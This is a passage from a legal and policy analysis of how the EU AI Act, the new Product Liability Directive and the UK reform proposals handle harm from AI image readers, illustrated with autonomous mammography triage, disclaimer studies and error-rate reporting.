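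Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even experienced radiologists did much worse after a wrong suggestion, so awareness may not be enough. A hospital that only warns its staff about this bias may satisfy the wording of the rule without making many patients safer.

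**Deployers' duties and explanations (Articles 26 and 86).** A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But the duty to notify affected people and the right to an explanation cover only Annex III systems. Under the Act, a patient will have no right to know that a medical device is reading their X-ray, although a student will have a right to know that exam software is watching for cheating. This difference is hard to justify by the size of the possible harm.

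The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, regardless of a system's risk class. Providers of systems that interact directly with people, such as Be My AI, must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of generative systems must also mark the output in a machine-detectable form, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to do so.

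Article 50 affects VLMs much more than detectors. A VLM that writes alternative text for a shop's photographs probably needs the mark because it generates text, while a car scanner that draws a box around a dent probably does not. Neither the mark nor a label on alternative text helps a blind visitor spot a wrong description.

**Incident reports (Article 73).** A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, providers still report harm to health under device law, and the AI Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights. Neither system requires a report to the patient, and both, like the American system, depend on someone noticing the error.

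The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, so both formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But they apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then they probably cover no systems, so a homeowner or patient who cites them today is unlikely to get an answer.

A company that turns another firm's general system into an X-ray reader becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must tell that company about the system's "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. This could be more useful than the FDA's proposed master files, because the information would go to the company building the product. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A firm that supplies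 only the model must instead agree in writing on the information it will share.

### Breast screening without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced an EU certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. European programmes usually have two radiologists read each scan, and the company says about 97% of scans are normal. The software sorts images into categories, so it is closer to a detector than a VLM. It is a Class IIb device, and at least one radiologist still reads every scan it does not class as clearly normal, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*.

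The certification lets Vara sell this function in the EU but does not oblige screening programmes to use it. The company accepts that programmes will not adopt it immediately and that some guidelines do not yet permit it.

Vara's post gives no false omission rate, the most important figure for a woman who receives an all-clear. The company points to its PRAIM study of 460,000 women at 12 German centres, where AI helped find more cancers and reduced radiologists' work, according to Femtech Insider. But radiologists read the scans in that study, so it is good evidence for AI as an assistant and only indirect evidence of how many cancers the software would miss alone.

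The company's main safeguard is ATMON, a monitoring system that tracks changes in equipment, the cancer detection rate and the share of women a site recalls for more tests. If these signals go outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Missed cancers are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose a site screens 2,000 women a month, the software clears 60% of the scans, and one cleared scan in 10,000 hides a cancer. The site would miss between one and two cancers a year this way. If a new mammography machine doubled the rate, the site would miss about three. Staff could need years to notice the difference, and many of the cancers would be found only through symptoms or at the next screening.

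Pooling data across sites makes it easier to detect faults that affect all of them. Vara says it handles more than 250,000 screenings a month. Under the same assumptions, total misses would rise from about 15 to 30 a month, and that increase is much easier to detect once the cancers have been diagnosed. A fault at one small site would hardly change the total, so ATMON's indirect signals are essential. An outside evaluator should test how reliably they catch deliberately introduced faults.

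Vara presents ATMON as its answer to the AI Act's human oversight rule. That rule will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and Vara may then be exempt because its product is already on the market. Vara can still reasonably argue that it would comply. Article 14 requires effective oversight of the system, but it generally requires people to confirm each result only for remote biometric identification. Lawmakers could have written a similar rule for medicine if they had wanted a doctor to check every scan.

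The opposing argument is that Article 14 also calls for people to be able to disregard a particular output, which they can't do if nobody looks at the scan. Radiologists who take over after ATMON raises an alarm can protect later patients, but they won't catch the earlier mistake unless they also recheck the scans already cleared. Regularly rereading a random sample would make the oversight more convincing, though it would find few cancers.

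Even when the high-risk duties apply, the Act won't require the clinic to tell the woman that no radiologist read her scan, because the notice and explanation rules don't cover a product that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Logs may not help her either. Germany invites women for screening every two years, and a clinic might delete the logs after six months, before her next scan. But the Act also requires a retention period suited to the system's purpose, so her lawyer could argue that the clinic must keep screening logs much longer.

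EU data-protection law may partly fill this gap. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it requires organisations to disclose them. An all-clear that no doctor has checked arguably qualifies. If it ends the search for a tumour the patient has, the clinic would have a weak case for arguing that the result left her situation unchanged.

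### The missing error rates

No article of the AI Act requires anyone to publish error rates for image readers outside the high-risk class, such as the roof scorer and the car scanner. Article 50 concerns whether people know they are dealing with AI. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to explain the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, so OpenAI must give this information to an app maker but not to the app's users. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

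The strongest reason to change this is that the people who pay for false alarms cannot measure how common they are, because a renter sees one disputed dent while the rental company can see thousands. Requiring companies to report a false discovery rate would also put vendors' favourable numbers, such as UVeye's, in context. A company that already tests its detector could report the figure cheaply.

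Classifying systems by purpose also produces odd results. Software that watches students for cheating is high-risk, but a gun detector that can bring armed police to the same school usually is not. The guidelines justify the short list as a way to avoid burdening most AI systems. That is a good reason not to impose the full set of high-risk duties on a car scanner, but a weaker reason not to require the publication of one or two rates.

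A better objection is that the rates could mislead. A roof scorer's false discovery rate depends on how many local roofs are in poor condition, and companies could choose easy test images. For a visual assistant, a single rate would combine results for tins, letters and medicine labels, so a user would learn little from it about the label in front of them. A useful rule would have to specify the task and test conditions, and somebody would have to keep those specifications up to date.

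Providers can also point to EU consumer law, which bans misleading claims, and data-protection law, which gives people some rights over automated decisions about them. Neither requires a company that makes no accuracy claim to measure its system's errors. For gun detectors, disclosing which weapons a system misses could help an attacker, but publishing only the share of alerts that were false would largely avoid that problem.

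EU lawmakers could better address these systems with a short separate duty than by adding them all to Annex III, which would also require risk-management files, conformity assessments and registration. The duty could apply when an image reader's output is used against a particular person, for example to support a damage bill or a nonrenewal. The Commission can extend Annex III on its own, but a separate duty would need a new amendment from Parliament and the Council, which spent the first half of 2026 postponing duties already in the Act.

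## The EU Product Liability Directive: suing over a misread image

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to let an injured patient claim compensation from the maker of the software without proving that anyone was careless. The AI Act gives her no claim for compensation. The new directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

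The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends the dispute over whether software is a product by including it in the definition. According to its preamble, this holds whether the software runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive covers both detectors and vision-language models (VLMs), whatever their risk class under the AI Act. It also covers free apps that a company supplies as part of its business.

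The directive's preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, and a company might argue that an X-ray report drafted by a VLM is information too. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The comparison with a newspaper looks weak, since the patient's complaint is about how a program processed her scan, and the preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has yet had the chance to decide this question.

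### The start date and the national laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many member states are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Some of the states with drafts have probably passed them since.

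The delay matters because a patient normally can't rely on an unimplemented directive against a private company. Her national court must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and she might be able to sue the state for her loss, but both routes are harder than an ordinary claim.

The new directive's original text covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive still covered those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closes the gap by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

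### Systems sold earlier and updated later

The old rules still apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. In EU product law, "placing on the market" normally refers to each individual item, so a hospital that buys an X-ray reader in January 2027 should come under the new rules even if other hospitals bought the same version in 2025. How this applies to a cloud service that a hospital joined years ago and the company has kept changing is less clear.

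An update can also bring an old system under the new rules if it amounts to a *substantial modification*, because the law then treats the result as a new product from the day of the change. Product safety law defines what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a change counts if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a hazard. An update that turned a detector of four findings into a VLM that drafts whole reports would almost certainly qualify, while a bug fix would not. Changes that a system makes to itself through continuous learning can also count.

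Makers of older systems therefore have a reason to avoid large updates, as they do under the AI Act's exemption for existing designs.

### Whom the patient can sue

Suppose a hospital in Zagreb buys an AI X-ray reader in January 2027. In March, the software reports "nothing found" on a woman's chest X-ray. The radiologist sees that result first and agrees with it. In November, another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the March image and has since spread.

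| Possible defendant | Liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| The software's maker | Yes, if the product was defective and caused the injury |
| The firm whose model the software uses | Yes, if the model was defective and made the whole product defective |
| The importer or the maker's authorised representative | Yes, if the maker is outside the EU |
| A distributor | Only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
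| The hospital | Only if it developed the software for its own use or substantially modified it |
| The radiologist | No, but the patient can claim malpractice under national law |

She can collect the full amount from any company that is liable. The maker can't pay her less because the radiologist also missed the tumour, although it may be able to recover part of the money from others later. In a comparable American case, the jury might divide the compensation according to each party's share of the blame. Under the directive, her own fault can reduce her claim, for example if she ignored a follow-up appointment.

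The developer of a general VLM has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the device maker's instructions. A developer that gives away an open model outside any commercial activity isn't liable. The patient loses little from this exemption, because a company that builds a free model into its product is liable for the model's defects, but she then depends on that company being able to pay.

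No contract can limit these rights, so the waiver and the $10,000 cap in Be My Eyes' terms would not stop a blind user in the EU from claiming under the Directive over a misread dose.

### Does a published error rate make a miss a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.

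Suppose the X-ray reader's instructions state a sensitivity of 90%. The maker will argue that nobody can expect software with a disclosed miss rate of one in ten to find every tumour, and that competent radiologists miss tumours too. The maker can add that the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective.

The patient can reply that warnings don't make an unsafe product safe. In the directive's preamble, the European Union rejects the idea that a maker can escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The test also concerns what the public may expect, and the public never sees the instructions. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is in the preamble's example, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. A tumour detector is similar, though its maker will say that it only assists a radiologist. The maker could not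 say that about software like Vara's, which can clear a mammogram with no radiologist looking at it.

The Directive doesn't directly settle whether a published rate excuses a miss or proves a defect. The most sensible reading is that it does neither, and that the court has to ask whether the product achieves that rate, whether the rate is good enough for the job, and whether the software does much worse than that rate for a particular group of patients or type of tumour.

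A single hospital can rarely tell whether the software misses more tumours than its label claims. If the hospital sees 10 tumours in a year and the software misses two, a product with a true sensitivity of 90% would still miss two or more about 26% of the time. If 20 such hospitals together see 200 tumours and the software misses 40, the chance of a 90% sensitive product doing at least that badly is below one in 10,000, so the label is almost certainly wrong for those hospitals. EU device law requires a device to perform as its maker intends, so these figures could also help the patient establish a breach of safety law.

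If the product does achieve 90%, her claim is harder to win. She might show that the tumour was large and obvious, or that the image was too poor to read and the software should have abstained. Honest figures therefore give a maker some protection. A maker that publishes no missed-tumour rate for its report-drafting VLM has less evidence to offer when the court asks what people could expect.

The preamble also allows courts to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of one software version are normally identical, so a defect proved in Zagreb could help a patient suing in Vilnius. She would still need to link that defect to her own scan.

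### Obtaining the company's records

Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made her claim plausible. The March X-ray, the software's "nothing found" result and an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible would probably be enough. She should then ask for the software version and threshold, test results for tumours of that size, and misses that other hospitals have reported.

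The company may have to compile a document that doesn't yet exist, such as a table of missed tumours by size. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. Requests must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. This will be a large change in countries where parties have traditionally had to disclose little. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the Directive goes further than Belgium's current rules, according to Reed Smith.

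The right to disclosure under Article 9 still has two limits. It begins only once the patient has sued, because national law still governs disclosure before a lawsuit. Erin Ralph had the same difficulty in Texas. It also applies only to the defendant, while the image, the AI's output and the record of what the radiologist did are mostly in the hospital's files. EU data-protection law should let the patient obtain her own scan and the AI's result, but she needs to know the result exists to ask for it.

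### What the court can presume

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Article 10 helps her with five presumptions, each of which the company can rebut.

| What the patient establishes | What the court presumes | In the missed-tumour case |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | Useful if the company withholds its test results |
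| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Possible if the software performs worse than its maker states |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect | Unlikely for one missed tumour |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation | Likely, since late treatment is the typical result of a missed tumour |
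| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Probably the most important one |

Some VLM errors are easier to prove as obvious malfunctions. If a scan fails to upload and the model still describes healthy lungs, the error is clear without statistics. Once the AI Act's duties apply to medical devices, software that can't keep the required logs could also trigger the second presumption.

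The last presumption exists largely for products like AI. The preamble lists machine learning among the technologies that can make proof too difficult, and a patient doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She must still show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. One missed tumour doesn't show that a system with a disclosed miss rate of one in ten is defective, so she will usually need the company's records before she can use the presumption.

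The lower standard for causation could decide the case. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with this tumour survive if treatment starts in March and 50 survive if it starts in November. Of the 50 who die after late treatment, 20 would have died anyway and 30 died because of the delay. If the woman dies, the chance that the delay caused her death is 60%. That makes the delay a likely cause, but it might not satisfy a court that usually demands a high degree of probability.

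If late treatment cut a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 30%, the same calculation would give about 14% (10 ÷ 70), and the presumption would not help her family. French courts often compensate patients for the lost chance itself, while German courts generally do not. The Directive covers personal injury but does not mention lost chances.

Causation also depends on whether the radiologist read the scan before or after seeing the AI's result. Here, she can argue that the "nothing found" result influenced the radiologist's reading. If the radiologist had recorded an opinion before opening the AI's result, the company could argue that its software didn't affect that reading. Reading first without the AI may be safer for patients, and may also shift liability from the company towards the hospital.

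Countries may apply the presumption differently. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". The Directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether their wording is allowed.

### The company's defences and their limits

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can send updates to its X-ray reader generally still controls it. If an update in February made the software worse at finding small tumours, the company can't escape liability by showing that the January version was sound.

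The Directive doesn't create a duty to update, but a company can be liable if it fails to supply an update that the product needs to stay safe. The company should not be liable if it supplies the update and a hospital fails to install it.

The *development risk defence* covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a company can't plead that its own engineers hadn't read the research. A company would now find it difficult to use this defence when a VLM answers without using the image, because Asadi and colleagues have published a way to test for that. The defence might cover a weakness specific to one rare tumour.

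It is less clear which period's knowledge counts for this defence. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on sale "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, which a company could read as letting it choose. The preamble doesn't settle the point, since one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats both alternatives. Counting the whole period of control fits the rest of the article better. A company that still controls its software in 2029 would then have to keep up with discoveries made in 2028. Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence. Finland will do so, while Germany retains the defence for most products.

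Certification doesn't protect the maker of a defective device. Under the Directive, compliance with the law is a defence only if complying caused the defect. That defence doesn't cover a device that misses tumours on X-rays, because no law requires it to miss them.

The patient has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to sue also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Since the AI Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that a medical device read her scan, the ten years could run out before she learns whom to sue.

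### Losses that fall outside

The Directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It also covers financial losses that result from these harms, such as lost wages after an injury. It doesn't cover *pure economic loss*, which is money lost without any of these harms. Privacy breaches and discrimination alone don't qualify for compensation either.

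Applied to events like those in the earlier American cases, the rule gives these results:

| If it happened in the EU | Could the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An app misreads a dose and the user bleeds internally | Yes |
| A missed track defect derails a train | Yes, for injured passengers and damaged belongings |
| A false gun alert leads police to handcuff a student | Only for physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm |
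| A car scanner produces a wrongful $440 bill | No |
| A wrong roof score ends a home insurance policy | No |

The homeowner would probably lose a claim under the directive even if the house burned down while uninsured. Fire damage is property damage, but the roof score did not cause the fire. The renter and the homeowner have to rely on contract law, consumer law or national negligence rules. Contract law may be enough for the renter, but the homeowner's insurer may have no duty to renew the policy.

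### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what its AI system did or failed to do. The Product Liability Directive mainly covers makers, but the proposed law could also have helped someone sue a deployer, such as a hospital that ignored the instructions.

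The proposal would have helped some people harmed by misread images more than others. Its disclosure rule would not have covered car scanners or home insurers' roof scorers, which aren't high-risk. National law would still have decided whether people could recover financial losses if they weren't injured. The preamble also excluded cases where AI only advised a human who then made the decision, so the proposal would have done little for the woman in Zagreb, whose scan a radiologist read, and more for a patient whose scan no radiologist had seen.

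The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in February 2025. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member handling it in Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that withdrawal would lead to a "fragmented patchwork" of 27 national liability systems. But in May, Parliament's consumer-protection committee recommended rejecting the text as redundant. It also criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*.

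A study Parliament published that July went further than either side. It found both directives inadequate and recommended a separate strict liability regime for high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. Such a regime might help patients, but it would again leave out the renter and the homeowner if it used the AI Act's list. The Commission formally withdrew its proposal on 6 October 2025, and in December Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

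### The October 2026 debate

Parliament returned to the question on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI rules. Recent intrusions by AI agents into other organisations' systems had revived interest in liability, and misread images were not the main concern.

Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house and asked why AI makers should be treated more gently. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating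 victims and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese rivals. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He said the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem. The centre-right was divided, since Voss called for liability requirements within an international inspection system.

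The new Directive will treat a dangerous X-ray reader much like a dangerous charger, so the charger comparison is weaker than it sounds for physical injuries. Benifei is right about fines, and the point matters most where the Product Liability Directive doesn't apply. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports an earlier claim by opponents that there is "no known case" outside existing law. This is true only in the sense that some national law will always apply. A homeowner can sue an insurer for negligence, but has little chance of proving it without seeing how the insurer's software scored the roof.

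Reviving the 2022 text would not help that homeowner much. Waiting has some merit because nobody knows yet how courts will use the new presumptions, but experience with the Product Liability Directive will not show how to deal with losses that it excludes.

### The Law Commission's proposals for England and Wales

The new Directive doesn't apply in England and Wales, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs strict liability for products. The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform there, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate for any change to take effect.

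Many of the provisional proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability* resemble the EU rules. Software and AI systems would count as products even when supplied online. People could claim for lost data, and the final deadline for claims would extend to 25 years for latent harm. The existing defences would remain, with changes for digital products. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) identifies a problem with the current law, which is that courts assess defects as of the time of supply. A patient harmed by a bad update two years later may therefore have no claim.

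The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". "Exceptional" sounds like a higher bar than the EU's "excessive". If proving a fault in machine learning becomes routine in court, a defendant could argue that the difficulty is no longer exceptional, even if it is still great for the patient. The Law Commission's list of main proposals does not add cover for money lost without injury or damage, so a renter wrongly charged for damage would probably gain nothing.

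Some lawyers doubt that AI needs a special regime. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that contract, negligence and other established law can largely deal with harm from AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). That conclusion concerns whether victims have a legal claim. The Law Commission is partly worried about whether they can prove it, since the few reported cases under the 1987 Act suggest that claimants struggle to prove defects in complex products.

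Northern Ireland is due to follow the EU Directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. For at least the next year, a patient in Belfast whose tumour AI software missed could therefore rely on the EU presumptions, while a patient in Birmingham would have to prove the same software defective under a 1987 Act.

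## Which disclosures reduce harm

A court can compensate a patient for a missed tumour only after the tumour has grown, whereas disclosure duties might prevent some of these injuries. Lawmakers could require a general warning, published error rates, a measure of uncertainty with each answer, access to the image, or reports of errors to a shared database. The general warning costs the least to provide and has some of the weakest evidence that it reduces harm.

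### The decline of the medical disclaimer

Many people who asked an AI model about a medical image used to get a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often this still happened. They gave 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to vision-language models from four companies, with questions such as "What does my chest X-ray mean?" They also gave language models 500 written medical questions. They submitted each image and question three times.

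The average share of answers about images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. For written questions, it fell from 26.3% for the only 2022 model to 0.97% for 2025 models.

The 1.05% figure is doubtful because it does not fit the paper's results for each model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers on images, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on 3.1% of skin images. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average across the four models is about 10%. The definition of a disclaimer was also narrow, since advice to consult a physician did not count.

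Later counts vary widely. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found such advice in 97% of 908 answers to patients' written questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models on back pain in November 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% (14 of 50) of answers about images, and those 50 answers came from five difficult cases.

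The definition does not explain all the variation. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* also looked for explicit statements of the model's limits and found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found none in the November 2024 version's answers about mammograms. The wording of the question, the type of image and the model version probably all matter.

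Companies may have a commercial reason to drop the warning. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies human–AI interaction at MIT, suggests that removing it makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case. They observe that no consistent, enforceable rule requires this across jurisdictions, according to Morton's *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*.

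### Do people heed a warning?

A mandatory disclaimer would help only if it changed what people do. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities in images with advice from an AI. Some of them saw the same disclaimer beside every piece of advice. According to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the disclaimer made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some versions of the test, but it generally did not help them tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

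Most answers from a useful system are correct, so a warning that makes users reject answers at random will mostly make them reject correct ones. If a system is right 90% of the time and users reject one answer in ten at random, then out of 1,000 answers they will reject 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones.

Stronger wording may not help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested instructions to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice, and found a benefit in only one of four experiments. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about symptoms. The share who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% for those without one. The answers also differed in accuracy and in the illness they covered, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer.

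*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect from moving a disclaimer or making it bolder. The survey had only 52 participants, and its measure is questionable because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as people who saw one.

Despite this evidence, a warning could work if it appeared mainly beside risky answers, but current models don't reliably place warnings this way. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested chatbots on fictional eye emergencies and found almost no linear relationship between DeepSeek R1's disclaimers and its share of potentially harmful answers.

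A general disclaimer costs a company almost nothing and may even reduce what it owes an injured user, as the Be My Eyes example showed. Lawmakers could reasonably require one notice at first use for people who don't know what a chatbot is. Repeating it with every answer has little support. A specific warning, such as "The dose is blurred, so take another photograph", is much better because the user can act on it.

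### Why one error rate is not enough

A single error rate can mislead the people who buy or use a system, even if the company measured it honestly.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of large tumours and 60% of small ones. If 90% of the tumours in the company's test are large, its overall sensitivity is 91.5%. At a screening clinic where half the tumours are small, the same detector will find only 77.5%. A clinic that has separate rates for large and small tumours can calculate the lower figure itself.

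Image quality has a similar effect. In tests by Garg and colleagues, results differed between clear and faulty photographs. A rate for the whole population can also hide a high miss rate in one group of patients. Companies should therefore publish false alarm and miss rates by condition, image quality and population, with the number of cases behind each rate.

The main cost is collecting enough cases. If a detector finds 45 of 50 tumours in one group of patients, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 78% and 97%. Reporting sensitivity for ten conditions at three levels of image quality in four groups of patients would require 120 such figures, or 6,000 confirmed cases at 50 each. Small companies will object that only their largest rivals can afford this, and that an update to the detector can make the figures obsolete.

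Regulators can address much of that objection by starting with the few errors that do the most harm and accepting data pooled from several hospitals. Companies should report the software version with each figure. After an update, the company could rerun the same test images, provided it had not used them to train the model.

No study appears to have tested whether publishing error rates for image readers reduces injuries. The mock-jury experiments show that such figures can change how people judge a radiologist, but they did not measure injuries. The argument for publication is that buyers need error rates to compare products and set up sensible checks.

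### Counting errors in free text

A detector's "nothing found" is either right or wrong, but a report from a VLM may contain ten statements, of which eight are right, one is wrong and one is too vague to judge. Evaluators can still calculate error rates if they agree on a method in advance:

1. Establish what the image shows, using independent readers or a better test.
2. Split the report into separate claims. "Small collapsed lung on the left" contains a finding, a size and a side.
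3. Mark each claim as supported, false or impossible to judge.
4. List the important findings that the report leaves out.
5. Grade each error by the harm it could cause.

Three rates then cover most of what a hospital needs:

false-claim rate = false claims ÷ all claims

omission rate = omitted findings ÷ all findings that the report should contain

serious-error rate = reports with at least one serious error ÷ all reports

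Disclosing the false-claim rate alone is not enough. Suppose 100 drafts contain 1,000 claims, 30 of them false (3%). Those errors could affect 30 drafts or only 10. If the model adds five true but routine statements to each draft, the rate falls to 2% even though every error remains. This padding doesn't change the serious-error rate.

Researchers already use parts of this method. Zhang and colleagues had experts judge 1,816 separate recommendations in models' answers to written questions. For scans, they calculated the share of key findings that each model mentioned. To make the recommendations easier to separate, they told the models to put only one in each point. A test of a commercial product should use the text the product normally writes, even if that is harder to split.

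*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from five vision-language models with reports from radiologists. Three radiologists judged the reports without knowing who or what had written them, and scored hallucinations separately from diagnostic quality, clinical acceptability and clarity of language. The patients also had a CT scan on the same day, which can show things that are hard to see on an X-ray.

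A report's measured accuracy depends on what it is checked against. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check each sentence of machine-written reports against the original radiologist's report. The model found support for only about 42% of the sentences. The other 58% weren't necessarily false, since a radiologist may leave out a true but unimportant detail.

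Results from different tests are also hard to compare, so the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* did not combine scores from different datasets or protocols. A regulator that wants hospitals to compare products would have to specify the test method and, ideally, keep a set of test images that no company has seen.

### The Pieces settlement

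Texas has already made one company, Pieces Technologies, explain its accuracy figures. The company sells software that summarizes hospital patients' condition and treatment. The software works with text, so its mistakes are not perception errors, but its buyers had the same difficulty judging free text. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

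If the error rate is counted per summary, Pieces would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. That was enough for such a test, but someone would still have had to check them.

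The state's attorney general alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and said the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises a measure of its output, it must either define the measure and explain how it was calculated or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations, including the risk of injury from inaccurate output.

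The duties in this settlement run through 2029, with periodic state monitoring, according to Rangel's (2024) *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, breaching such an agreement is initial evidence that the company broke consumer law, and the agreement doesn't take away individuals' right to sue.

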